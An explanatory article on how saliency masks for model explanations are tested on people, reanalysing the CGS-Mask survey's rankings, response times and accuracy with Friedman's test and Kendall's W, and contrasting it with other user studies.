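# Testing saliency masks on people: rankings, response times and accuracy

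## What a saliency mask is and what people can be asked about it

A saliency mask is a grid of scores that shows which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. The input may be a photograph, a sentence or a series of measurements over time, and the mask has one score for each pixel, word or measurement. When the scores are drawn over an image, the result is usually called a saliency map. Methods for computing these scores began with image classifiers in the early 2010s. They are meant to give people some idea of why a model answered as it did when its internal workings are too complicated to follow. To test whether the masks do this, researchers have shown them to participants and recorded what the participants choose, how long they take and how often they are right.

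### The grid and its scores

Suppose a hospital records D features of a patient (heart rate, blood pressure and so on) at T time steps, and a model predicts from these D × T numbers whether the patient will survive. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the mask for that input as a grid with D rows and T columns. The entry m(d,t) is the importance of feature d at time t for this one prediction, on a scale from 0 (hardly mattered) to 1 (mattered a great deal). The definition closely follows *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021), which uses rows for time steps and columns for features.

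Both papers compute the scores by perturbation. An algorithm replaces some measurements with uninformative values, such as the feature's average over time, then feeds the altered record to the model and checks how much the prediction changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar look for a small set of measurements that is enough to preserve the prediction, while Lu and colleagues look for the set whose replacement changes it most.

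Here is a small invented mask with D = 3 and T = 5:

| Feature | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Temperature | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

This is a real-valued mask, since its scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (Lu and colleagues call it a numerical mask). A binary mask contains only 0s and 1s. To turn a real-valued mask into a binary one, choose a threshold α, write 1 wherever the score is at least α, and write 0 everywhere else. With α = 0.5 the example becomes:

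| Feature | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Converting the mask to binary changes which feature is most important. In the real-valued mask, the blood-pressure scores add up to 2.5 and the heart-rate scores to 2.1, so blood pressure is the most important feature by total score. In the binary mask, heart rate leads 3 to 1 because four blood-pressure scores of 0.4 became 0. In an experiment that compares binary with real-valued masks, the right answer may therefore depend on which mask a participant sees, even when both masks come from the same scores.

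The choice of threshold also matters a good deal, and there is no standard rule for it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, use the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. In the example that is 0.45, which gives the same binary mask as before. They mention earlier work that set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean score. Here that is just above 0.6, which leaves heart rate and blood pressure with one cell each. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which presents a method for explaining image classifiers, fixes the area instead. For the older methods in its comparison, it keeps just enough of the highest-scoring pixels to cover exactly the same area as the new method's highlighted region. CGS-Mask needs no threshold, because its algorithm works with 0s and 1s from the start and arranges the 1s in strips of consecutive time steps.

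### How masks are drawn

Participants see a mask through some visual display of its scores. The display can be a table of digits like the ones above, or a grid of coloured cells, with green for important and red for unimportant. For a sentence, shading behind the words can show the scores. For a photograph or a curve, the usual choice is a heatmap, which gives each score its own colour.

Zhao and colleagues show how closely these drawings are related. Their heatmap has a lower and an upper limit. Scores below the lower limit get the darkest colour, scores above the upper limit get the brightest, and the colours in between change evenly. When the two limits are equal, the heatmap becomes a binary mask. A contour drawing is between the two, with a few curves (five in their experiment) that each join points of equal score. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review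 of 68 user studies of saliency maps, also found blurring, outlines, bounding boxes and clouds of pixels. Some studies put the map beside the image, some laid it on top, and others hid everything except the most relevant areas.

### Easy to read, and wrong about the model

Legibility is how easily a person can read off the content of a mask. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a number for it, the mask entropy:

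S = −Σ [ m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m) ]

where the sum runs over the cells. A cell at 0 or 1 adds nothing. A cell at 0.5 adds the most, about 0.69, since such a score leaves the reader unsure whether the measurement mattered. In their example, three cells at 0.9 and seven at 0 have an entropy of about 0.98, against 6.93 for ten cells at 0.5. Every binary mask has an entropy of exactly zero. But so does a binary mask with its 1s scattered at random over a large grid, and nobody would call that easy reading. Low entropy is at best a guess about what people will find legible.

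Correctness, which many authors call faithfulness or fidelity, depends on the mask and the model, not on the reader. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, uses a strict definition in which a faithful map marks all the regions that substantially influence the model's output and no others.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave the classic example of a mask that is legible but not correct. They applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that classifies photographs. This saliency method traces the prediction back through the network's layers and discards negative signals on the way. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the map clearly showed the bird. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, block by block starting from the output, until none of its training remained, and the map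 stayed the same. An edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

Anyone can read such a map as showing that the bird mattered and the background did not. But if a map stays the same after everything the network learned has been erased, it cannot show what the network learned. Other methods passed this check, including Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, blurry maps. Grad-CAM is very common, and researchers still use it on new kinds of network, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

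A mask could also be perfectly correct but impossible for any reader to understand. For example, a real-valued mask for 31 features over 48 hours contains 1,488 scores. Legibility is also different from persuasiveness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the word plausibility for an explanation's power to persuade, and separates it from faithfulness. It notes that faithfulness has no direct test, because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, and that the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

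### Four questions for participants

The simplest question is which mask people prefer. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe a version in which people must pick the better of two explanations. With more masks, people can rank them. In *ShapBPT* (2026), participants saw a photograph with four colour-coded maps from unnamed methods; in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), they had seven maps to put in order. A forced ranking makes people place every mask, with no ties and no option to reject them all. There is no right answer, and the ranking shows only which masks people preferred among those offered, so even the top one may be poor.

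Experimenters can also ask people what a mask shows and check their answers against the mask itself. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), which compares two interfaces for clinical predictions, includes a task where participants name the feature that contributed most to a patient's prediction. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), people saw a heatmap without its text prompt and judged which object in the picture it highlighted. A high score means that the mask is legible but is no evidence that it is correct, since the map of the junco would also score very well.

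A third option is to ask people for the correct label of the input. Participants in *MorphoSHAP* saw a heatmap beside a partly hidden photograph and answered "What is this object?" If people do better with the mask than without it, the mask helped with the task, but perhaps for reasons that have little to do with the model. For instance, it may have drawn their eyes to the part of the picture that contains the object.

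Finally, a study can give people an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. This is called forward simulation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it as a stand-in for understanding, on the assumption that nobody can predict a model's answers reliably without some grasp of its rule. That assumption is shaky for everyday photographs. If a model is right 95% of the time, a participant who ignores the mask and correctly names every object will also predict the model's answer 95% of the time. Naming the object and predicting the model's answer differ only when the model is wrong. If it classifies a photograph of a beagle on a lawn as grass, "beagle" is the right label but the wrong prediction. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial curves about which nobody has prior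 knowledge, but they still regard prediction as one of several abilities that count towards understanding.

### Experts, lay people or nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do all or part of their actual work. For example, doctors diagnose patients using an explanation, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can do it, which is cheaper and allows larger samples. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formula, such as mask entropy, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most suitable once experiments with people have validated the formula, but it can also be used for immature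 methods or when experiments on people would be unethical.

They add that the claim should match the type of evaluation. This matters for masks because fewer than one in ten of the studies in Müller's review recruited specialists in the subject of the images. A survey in which the public ranks masks of hospital data can show what the public prefers, but a claim about doctors at the bedside has to be tested on doctors.

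### Terms of experimental design

Response time is the time from when the question appears to when the participant answers. It includes reading the question, searching the mask and pressing a key. Participants can shorten it by guessing, so it means little without accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Of the studies in Müller's review, 78% measured accuracy and only 15% measured solution time.

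Accuracy must be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would produce. With four equally likely options, it is 25%. Baer and colleagues used two classes in equal numbers, so their chance level is 50%. If 80% of the curves had belonged to one class, a participant could have scored 80% by always naming it. When there are few trials, a participant who guesses can also score well above chance by luck. Someone who tosses a coin on each of 20 trials will get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* addresses guessing differently, by requiring participants to write "I cannot tell" when they could not find an answer with reasonable effort.

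A control condition is a version of the experiment without the thing being tested. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, stresses the need for a baseline without explanations. A study can have more than one baseline. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), one group worked with no AI, one received only the AI's recommendations, and one received recommendations with explanations. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanations. A mask might also affect people simply because it highlights something, by making them look harder or distracting them. A random-mask control, in which the highlighting is random, separates that effect from the effect of the explanation.

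In a between-participant design, each person sees one condition, and the experimenter compares groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but people differ a lot, so the groups must be fairly large. In a within-participant design, each person sees every condition and serves as their own comparison. This removes much of that variation, but practice, fatigue and memory can then affect the results. Many studies mix the two designs. Zhao and colleagues showed each of their 90 participants only one style of drawing, so that nobody would compare styles, but showed everyone maps that were too large for the object, too small, or partly off it.

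Experimenters deal with order effects by counterbalancing, which means varying the order so that no condition always comes first, when people are fresh and unpractised, or last. Two conditions need only two orders, but seven maps have 5,040, so the art-history study drew a random order for each participant. Positions on the screen should also vary, and *ShapBPT* shuffled its four maps from task to task. Shuffling does not stop people from remembering an answer, so the healthcare study wrote two equally difficult blocks of questions about different patients, one for each interface.

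## Ranking six masks: the CGS-Mask survey

Lu and colleagues presented CGS-Mask in 2024 at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI. Most of their paper uses formulas to compare the method with others. It ends with a pilot study in which 254 people ranked six masks and also did a timed search for the most important feature in masks. CGS-Mask easily ranked first, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it lets users easily understand a model's decisions. A ranking cannot support so strong a conclusion, but it does establish something, and the published counts allow a closer analysis than the paper gives.

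### How CGS-Mask places its strips

CGS-Mask is short for cellular genetic strip mask. A strip is a run of consecutive time steps in one row of the grid, defined by a feature, a starting time and a length. A five-hour heart-rate strip that starts at hour 30 puts 1s in the heart-rate row from hour 30 to hour 34. Cells that no strip covers stay at 0. For hospital records with 31 features over 48 hours, Lu and colleagues used 35 strips of two to six hours, which covered 149 of the 1,488 cells, about a tenth.

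There are too many possible arrangements to try them all, so the algorithm evolves good ones. It starts with 100 random masks on a ten-by-ten board. Each mask gets a fitness score, which is the change in the model's prediction when uninformative values replace the measurements under the strips. In every generation, a mask has a 70% chance of mating with a neighbour on the board that is at least as fit. The offspring takes each strip from one of its parents, more often the fitter one. Less often, a new random strip replaces an old one, or a strip moves a few steps earlier or later, which helps when it has the right feature and length but the wrong start. After 100 generations, the algorithm returns the fittest mask. In the hospital experiment, the best fitness rose from 0.003 to 0.125 and levelled off, and a mask took about five seconds to compute.

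Lu and colleagues also ran the search with strips only one cell long, so the mask was still binary but its 1s could land anywhere. On the hospital data, the effect on the model's prediction barely changed (0.082, against 0.084 with full strips), but the number of places where the score jumps from one time step to the next rose from 46 to 83. The strips seem to make the mask tidier without much changing how well it finds the inputs that affect the prediction.

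### The five other methods

Feature occlusion (FO) replaces one measurement at a time with a random number and scores the measurement's importance by how much the prediction changes. The random number may be unrealistic, such as a heart rate no living patient has. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced augmented feature occlusion (AFO), which draws the replacement from values the feature takes in the data.

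Their own method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), scores a new measurement by how much of the latest change in the prediction it explains. For a measurement x that arrives at time t, the score is

I(x, t) = KL( p(now) ‖ p(before) ) − KL( p(now) ‖ p(before, plus x) )

Here p(now) is the model's prediction from all the data up to time t, p(before) is its prediction one step earlier, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death goes from 20% to 60% in an hour, a divergence of 0.38. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 55%, the remaining divergence is almost 0, so heart rate scores about 0.38. If the new temperature alone would have left the risk at 20%, temperature scores 0. A measurement that alone would have lowered the risk to 10% scores about −0.37. FIT estimates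 what the model would have predicted from one new measurement by using a second model to generate plausible values for the others.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input that the user picks. It traces the difference back through the network's layers and divides it among the measurements. DeepLIFT is fast because it needs only one backward pass, but it requires access to the inside of the network, unlike CGS-Mask, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

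Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, is the method most similar to CGS-Mask. It gives every cell a score of 0.5, then adjusts the scores over about 1,000 rounds. In each round it blends measurements with values of the same feature at nearby times, blending more where the score is low. A penalty pulls a chosen share of the scores towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The penalty's weight typically grows a thousandfold during the run, so the finished mask is almost binary. Users can add another penalty that discourages jumps in score between neighbouring time steps.

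### Why every binary mask has zero entropy

Lu and colleagues report the mask entropy of each method, a sum to which a cell with score m adds h(m) = −[ m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m) ]. At m = 1, the first product is 1 × ln 1, which is 0, and the second is 0 × ln 0. Although ln 0 is undefined, m ln m approaches 0 as m does (it is about −0.05 at m = 0.01 and −0.0009 at m = 0.0001), so by convention 0 × ln 0 counts as 0 and h(1) = 0. Setting m = 0 swaps the two products, so h(0) = 0 as well. A binary mask has only these two scores, so its entropy is zero. Any score strictly between 0 and 1 makes both logarithms negative and h(m) positive, so only binary masks have zero entropy.

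CGS-Mask always scores zero, whatever the data. Applying a threshold to the importance scores from FIT or DeepLIFT can give the same result.

For real-valued masks, the entropy also depends on how the scores are rescaled to the range 0 to 1. A simple method is to subtract the lowest score from each score and divide by the range. With this method, five cells with raw scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have an entropy of 1.82. If the 5 becomes 100, the other four rescaled scores are all close to 0 and the entropy falls to 0.29, although the order of the cells is the same.

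Another measure in the paper also favours binary masks, though less obviously. On invented data, where the important cells are known, Lu and colleagues compute the share of them that a mask finds at each threshold and average over all thresholds between 0 and 1. A cell with a score of 0.3 counts as found for 30% of the thresholds, so the result is the average score of the important cells. In one of these experiments, CGS-Mask reached 0.81 and FO 0.14. Yet FO had a precision of 1.00, precision being the share of highlighted cells that were important. Its result was low because it gave the important cells low scores after rescaling.

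### The counts

People aged 5 to 83 filled in an electronic questionnaire, including computer science students, primary school children, retired people and internet users. The ranking question showed six masks without naming the methods, with salient regions in green and the rest in red. Lu and colleagues published how often each mask took each place. The rank sums here are calculated from those counts, with a first place adding 1, a second place 2, and so on.

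| Mask | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Rank sum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGS-Mask | 168 | 37 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 23 | 473 | 1.86 |
| Dynamask | 14 | 155 | 45 | 13 | 23 | 4 | 650 | 2.56 |
| FO | 28 | 19 | 93 | 83 | 17 | 14 | 846 | 3.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 14 | 15 | 70 | 69 | 40 | 46 | 1,006 | 3.96 |
| FIT | 22 | 14 | 18 | 39 | 70 | 91 | 1,156 | 4.55 |
| AFO | 8 | 14 | 12 | 45 | 99 | 76 | 1,203 | 4.74 |

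Every row and column of counts adds up to 254, as it should in a forced ranking. Of the participants, 66% ranked CGS-Mask first and 87% ranked it in their top three.

At least 66% of participants preferred CGS-Mask to any single other mask, because that share ranked it first. The true share may be higher, because people who ranked it second also preferred it to four of the other masks. For Dynamask, the counts give a tighter limit. Dynamask has only 14 first places, so at most 14 of the 37 people who ranked CGS-Mask second can have ranked Dynamask first. The other 23 must have preferred CGS-Mask to Dynamask, which raises the minimum to 191 people, or 75%.

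The same reasoning gives a weaker result for the supplementary survey of 54 people with medical backgrounds. CGS-Mask had the largest share of any of the six masks, at 42.6% (23 people), but 31 people preferred something else. If they had chosen only between CGS-Mask and Dynamask, most might have picked Dynamask. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but the gap between 66% and 43% is larger than chance would usually produce. Lu and colleagues present this survey as further support for their method in specialised fields, but it also suggests that people with medical training liked the strips less than the public did.

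### Friedman's test and Kendall's W

The paper gives no significance test for the ranking, but the table contains all the data needed to run one. Friedman's test checks whether a set of rankings could plausibly have come from people with no shared preferences. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* explains the test for algorithms ranked on many data sets. Here the masks correspond to the algorithms and the participants to the data sets.

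If all N = 254 participants had ordered the k = 6 masks at random, each mask would have an expected average rank of 3.5 and an expected rank sum of 889. The test adds up the squared distances between the actual rank sums R and this expected value:

χ² = 12 / [N k (k + 1)] × Σ (R − 889)²

The distances are −416 for CGS-Mask, −239 for Dynamask, −43 for FO, 117 for DeepLIFT, 267 for FIT and 314 for AFO. Their squares add up to 415,600, which makes χ² about 467. With six masks the statistic has five degrees of freedom. Random rankings would produce a value above 11.1 in one survey in twenty and above 20.5 in one in a thousand, so chance can't explain this result.

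A large χ² means only that some masks differ. Demšar recommends the Nemenyi test to find out which ones. It treats two average ranks as different if they are further apart than a critical difference, which for six masks and 254 people is 2.850 × √(42 / 1,524), or about 0.47. Every pair of masks in the table differs by more than that except FIT and AFO, which are 0.19 apart.

Kendall's W measures how much the participants agreed, from 0 for no common tendency to 1 for complete agreement. If all 254 had given the same order, the rank sums would have been 254, 508 and so on up to 1,524, and their squared distances from 889 would have added up to 1,129,030. The actual total was 415,600, so W is 415,600 / 1,129,030, or about 0.37. The average correlation between two participants' rankings is also about 0.37, which is moderate.

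χ² and W express the same quantity on different scales, since χ² = N(k − 1)W. With 254 people, even a W of 0.01 would give a χ² of 12.7, which is significant at the 5% level. Much of the very large χ² therefore comes from the sample size, and W is the better measure of how much people's preferences agreed.

### What the participants were judging

The paper describes the ranking criterion in two ways. According to the main text, participants ranked the masks by how well they helped the user understand which features mattered and when. According to the appendix, the criterion was how well the masks helped to distinguish green regions from red ones quickly.

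These are different tasks. People can tell green from red without understanding anything about a model, and a mask with only those two colours has an obvious advantage over one with shades in between. If the appendix is right, the question comes close to asking which mask is binary. The wording in the main text is broader, but it also suits CGS-Mask, because an unbroken strip makes it easy to see when a feature started and stopped mattering.

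With either wording, participants could judge only how the masks looked, because they had no access to the model and could not check whether the strips were in the right place. Lu and colleagues tested this by replacing the tenth of the hospital measurements that each method rated highest. The model's predictions changed most for CGS-Mask (0.084), followed by Dynamask (0.072), with FO, DeepLIFT and FIT at about 0.035. This is some evidence about correctness, although the comparison favours CGS-Mask, whose search maximises almost exactly this quantity. The survey ranking adds nothing to that evidence. A mask with 35 strips in random places would have had the same two colours and clean edges, and the public might have ranked it just as highly. Including one as a control would have shown whether they did.

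The survey also doesn't show which part of the design people liked, since CGS-Mask is both binary and arranged in strips. The paper's measurements on the hospital data offer a hint, though they include no figures for AFO.

| Mask | Average rank in the survey | Mask entropy | Jumps between neighbouring time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGS-Mask | 1.86 | 0.00 | 46 |
| Dynamask | 2.56 | 0.77 | 92 |
| FO | 3.33 | 62.35 | 119 |
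| DeepLIFT | 3.96 | 37.65 | 130 |
| FIT | 4.55 | 27.83 | 123 |

The two masks with almost no entropy came first and second. Among the other three, however, masks with higher entropy ranked better, from FO at the top to FIT at the bottom. The number of jumps fits the ranking better, with only DeepLIFT and FIT out of order. Perhaps people care more about unbroken regions than about avoiding middling scores. Five methods are too few to be sure, and the entropies and jumps are averages over many patients, while each participant saw only one mask from each method. Lu and colleagues had already computed a binary mask with one-cell strips, which would have been the ideal seventh option. If it had ranked low, that would have shown that the strips mattered, while a high rank would have shown that two colours were enough.

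The appendix describes a single ranking question. If that was the only one, the survey had 254 participants but only one example of each method's output. Friedman's test accounts for chance in which participants were sampled, but not in which input was chosen. Strips might suit a record much less well if its important measurements are scattered over many features and hours, and adding more participants would not reveal this.

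### The 23 last places

CGS-Mask received 5 fourth places, 5 fifth places and 23 last places. Participants who answered at random would spread their answers evenly over all six positions. About 30 such participants could account for 5 answers in each position, but that would leave about 18 last places unexplained.

The most likely explanation is that some people read the scale backwards and gave their favourite a 6. Someone who agreed with the majority but reversed the scale would have ranked Dynamask fifth and either AFO or FIT first. Dynamask received 23 fifth places, compared with 13 fourth places and 4 last places. FIT received more first places (22) than second (14) or third (18), which is odd for a mask that most people ranked near the bottom.

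This evidence is circumstantial, since the table does not show which answers came from the same person. Some of the 23 may have disliked the mask. Others may have been colour-blind and seen a nearly blank mask, because it uses only red and green, which people with the most common kinds of colour blindness confuse. If all 23 did reverse the scale, the published table understates CGS-Mask's lead, and correcting their answers would improve its average rank from 1.86 to 1.41.

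### What forced ranking separates and what it hides

A forced ranking of six masks gives 15 pairwise comparisons from one question. It also avoids a well-known problem with rating scales, where one person gives everything a 4 and another never goes above 3. And it can separate options that ratings leave almost tied.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, collected both ratings and a forced choice from 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw saliency maps for 20 small images. The maps came from three versions of an image classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, and one with adversarial training and an extra step that smooths the network's internal signals. For each map, the students rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree)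 to 5 (strongly agree), that it gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification. They then saw the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (average rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (average rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Picked as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

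The average trust ratings of the two adversarial versions are only 0.06 apart, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. Yet in the side-by-side choice, more than twice as many students picked the smoothed version. Part of the contrast may come from the change of question, since the choice was about comprehensibility rather than trust, and the ratings for information were already 0.34 apart. A choice can also turn a small difference into a large majority, because it records which map each person prefers but not by how much. If everyone in a group finds one map very slightly clearer than another, that map gets 100% of the votes.

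Even the winning map's ratings averaged only 3.33 and 3.14, a little above the neutral midpoint of 3. Knowing only that 58% had picked it, a reader might think the students found it a good explanation, when on the whole they were lukewarm. The CGS-Mask survey has a ranking but no ratings, so its 168 first places could have come from people who found the mask very helpful or from people who found all six baffling and chose the neatest.

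The rankings also don't show indifference. A participant who saw no difference between FIT and AFO still had to put one above the other, and the table counts that arbitrary choice as a preference. Average ranks also depend on which masks are compared. If the survey had offered only CGS-Mask and Dynamask, both averages would have been between 1 and 2, and Dynamask would have looked far closer to the top than it does at 2.56 among six.

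A forced choice may also give too much weight to the most noticeable difference between the options. Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026), in *What Catches the Eye?*, showed 65 people pairs of mock newspaper pages about unemployment and asked which page they preferred. The infographics on the pages differed in colour, in type of graphic and in whether they included a point of comparison, such as the national average or a percentage scale. The comparison accounted for 58.5% of the variation in preferences, the type of graphic for 29.2% and colour for 12.3%. Das and colleagues warn that the method probably inflated the 58.5% figure, because people who must choose often decide by the most noticeable difference and ignore the rest, and the comparison was the most noticeable difference between the pages. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from earlier research, and they did not test it by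 running a version of the study with ratings.

If the same thing happened with the masks, the solid green strips of CGS-Mask would have stood out, and the almost binary Dynamask would have come closest to them. A participant who went by that alone would have ranked CGS-Mask first and Dynamask second, as the majority did, without looking at which features or hours either mask marked.

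## Timing the search for the most important feature

In the CGS-Mask questionnaire, participants also named the most important feature in each of three masks. They took about a third as long with the binary mask as with the real-valued ones, and they were right about twice as often. This is better evidence of legibility than the ranking, because participants had to use the masks and not just say which they liked. But the two formats required very different amounts of work, and that alone could explain much of the result.

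### The three questions

Each mask had four rows, one for each feature (A to D), and ten columns, one for each time step. Lu and colleagues told participants that the most important feature was the one whose row had the largest sum of scores. The first and third questions (Q1 and Q3) used real-valued masks, and the second (Q2) used a binary mask. They recorded how long each participant took on each mask, but published the results for Q1 and Q3 only as an average.

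| | Binary mask (Q2) | Real-valued masks (Q1 and Q3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 6.26 ± 4.62 s | 19.22 ± 15.04 s |
| Correct answers | 85.4% | 40.6% |
| Chance level | 25% | 25% |

If all 254 participants answered every question, these percentages correspond to 217 right answers out of 254 for the binary mask and 206 out of 508 for the real-valued masks. Guessing would have produced about 127 right answers out of 508, so people got some information from the real-valued masks, but not much.

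A simple correction for guessing widens the gap. If a share k of the participants know the answer and the others pick one of the four features at random, the share of right answers is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives about 81% for the binary mask and 21% for the real-valued masks.

Q1 and Q3 may have differed a lot in difficulty, but their average accuracy was 40.6%, so neither could have exceeded about 81% even if nobody had answered the other correctly. The binary mask therefore had a higher accuracy than either of the other two.

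It is unclear what the participants saw on their screens. The appendix mentions masks "containing specific saliency scores", which suggests printed digits but could also describe coloured cells, with or without digits. It is also unclear where the masks came from. Lu and colleagues label Q2 as CGS-Mask but name no method for Q1 or Q3. None of their data sets has four features and ten time steps, so the masks were probably either excerpts or made up for the test.

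### Counting ones and adding decimals

To find the row with the largest sum in a binary mask, a participant only has to count the 1s in each row and compare four whole numbers. If the 1s in each row form a single strip, the participant can compare the four lengths without counting, because the longest strip has the largest sum.

Adding up four rows of ten decimals takes 36 additions, nine per row, and the participant has to remember the earlier totals while working on the later ones. An average of 19.22 seconds leaves about half a second per addition, even if reading the question and answering took no time. Hardly anyone can add decimals that fast, so most participants must have guessed or taken a shortcut, such as picking the row with the most high scores. The youngest participants were 5 years old and could not have added decimals.

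If the masks showed colours without digits, participants had no numbers to add. They would have had to judge by eye whether a long, pale row outweighed a short, bright one. This is also harder than comparing lengths, but it tests visual estimation rather than arithmetic.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) provides independent evidence that response times in such tasks depend on the amount of calculation. The researchers asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what small models would predict. The models were decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions), logistic regressions (weighted sums) and small neural networks. For the last two, participants used a form to work through the multiplications and additions one at a time. The researchers counted the operations that each prediction required. In one illustration, an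 input that passes through five levels of a decision tree requires 17 operations, and one that passes through ten requires 32.

The more operations a prediction required, the longer people took, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy for decision trees clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend for the other two models. Slack and colleagues also describe six earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complicated sets of rules slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy.

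This evidence suggests that people would be slower with the real-valued masks because they had more to calculate. But in the CGS-Mask study, unlike in Slack and colleagues' study, accuracy also fell sharply. One possible reason is that Slack and colleagues gave people boxes to fill in, paid them, and analysed only the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had fully tried. People shown 40 decimals in a general questionnaire have much less reason to work through them.

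The binary mask saves people arithmetic, which is an advantage if they need row sums, but a computer can also do the sums. If the total had been printed at the end of each row, people using the real-valued masks would have had to compare only four numbers, and the binary mask might have lost its whole lead. Testing this version would have shown how much of the 13-second gap came from the arithmetic.

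Row sums also don't depend on timing, so shuffling the ten scores within a row would not change the right answer. But CGS-Mask is mainly meant to show when each feature mattered. In this test, the strips could help only by making the 1s easier to count. A question such as "When did feature B start to matter?" would have tested the design more directly, and it requires no addition with either format.

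### One binary mask between two real-valued ones

People usually get faster as they become used to a task. If the binary mask had come last, practice would have given it an unfair advantage. Lu and colleagues put it in the middle to remove this bias, and for a steady practice effect the method works exactly. Let R be the time a real-valued mask would take without practice and B the time for a binary one, and suppose each question makes people c seconds faster on the next:

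- Q1 takes R
- Q2 takes B − c
- Q3 takes R − 2c

The average time for Q1 and Q3 is R − c. Subtracting the time for Q2, which is B − c, cancels c and leaves R − B, the difference in time between the formats.

But practice is rarely that steady. People often learn most from the first question, when they also have to work out what the task is. If this added 10 seconds to Q1 only, the average for the real-valued masks would rise by 5 seconds, and 5 seconds of the 13-second gap would be unrelated to the format. Explaining the entire gap this way would require about 26 extra seconds on Q1. That seems too much, but separate times for Q1 and Q3 would have shown whether it was. The easy second question may also have affected the third by leading people to expect another answer they could see at a glance.

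The larger weakness is that the study used only one binary mask. The largest row sum is harder to find when the second largest is close to it. Row sums of 8, 3, 2 and 1 are quick to compare in either format, while 4.1 and 4.0 are hard to tell apart without careful addition. Lu and colleagues don't give the row sums, so Q2 may have been an easy example. As with the ranking, more participants would not fix this.

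The paper describes the binary mask's response time as significantly shorter but names no statistical test. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about one second, so the 13-second gap is very unlikely to come from chance differences between participants. It is uncertain whether the gap would be the same for other masks.

To separate format from difficulty, an experimenter could take many real-valued masks, make a binary version of each, and give every participant one version or the other. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs, using the same images for binary masks, contours and heatmaps. They tested each style on 30 people, with 60 trials per person. In each trial, participants saw nine drawings of one saliency map, made with different settings such as the threshold, and selected all those that captured the object in the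 photograph. The researchers analysed the results with a mixed-effects model, which gives each person their own baseline so that a few very lenient participants do not distort the comparison.

People accepted more of the nine drawings when the map and the object overlapped more, but the size of the increase depended on the drawing style. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the area the map and the object share, divided by the total area they cover together. For each 0.1 increase in overlap, people accepted about 0.85 more contour drawings and 0.80 more heatmaps, but only 0.44 more binary masks. One participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, apparently ignoring the dimmer areas around it. Another participant, who saw the same map as binary masks, accepted only three.

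People can therefore use shading well when judging whether a map fits an object. A heatmap can show a patch beside the bear as dim, and so unimportant, while a binary mask must either include it fully or leave it out. Participants had little chance to benefit from shading in the row-sum question because they first had to add up the shades.

### Averages of skewed times

Response times are usually skewed, with many short times and a long tail of slow ones, because nobody can answer in less than zero seconds but a distracted participant may take minutes. The times in the CGS-Mask test appear to be skewed too. If they followed a symmetric bell curve with the published averages and spreads, about 9% of the times for binary masks and 10% of those for real-valued masks would be negative.

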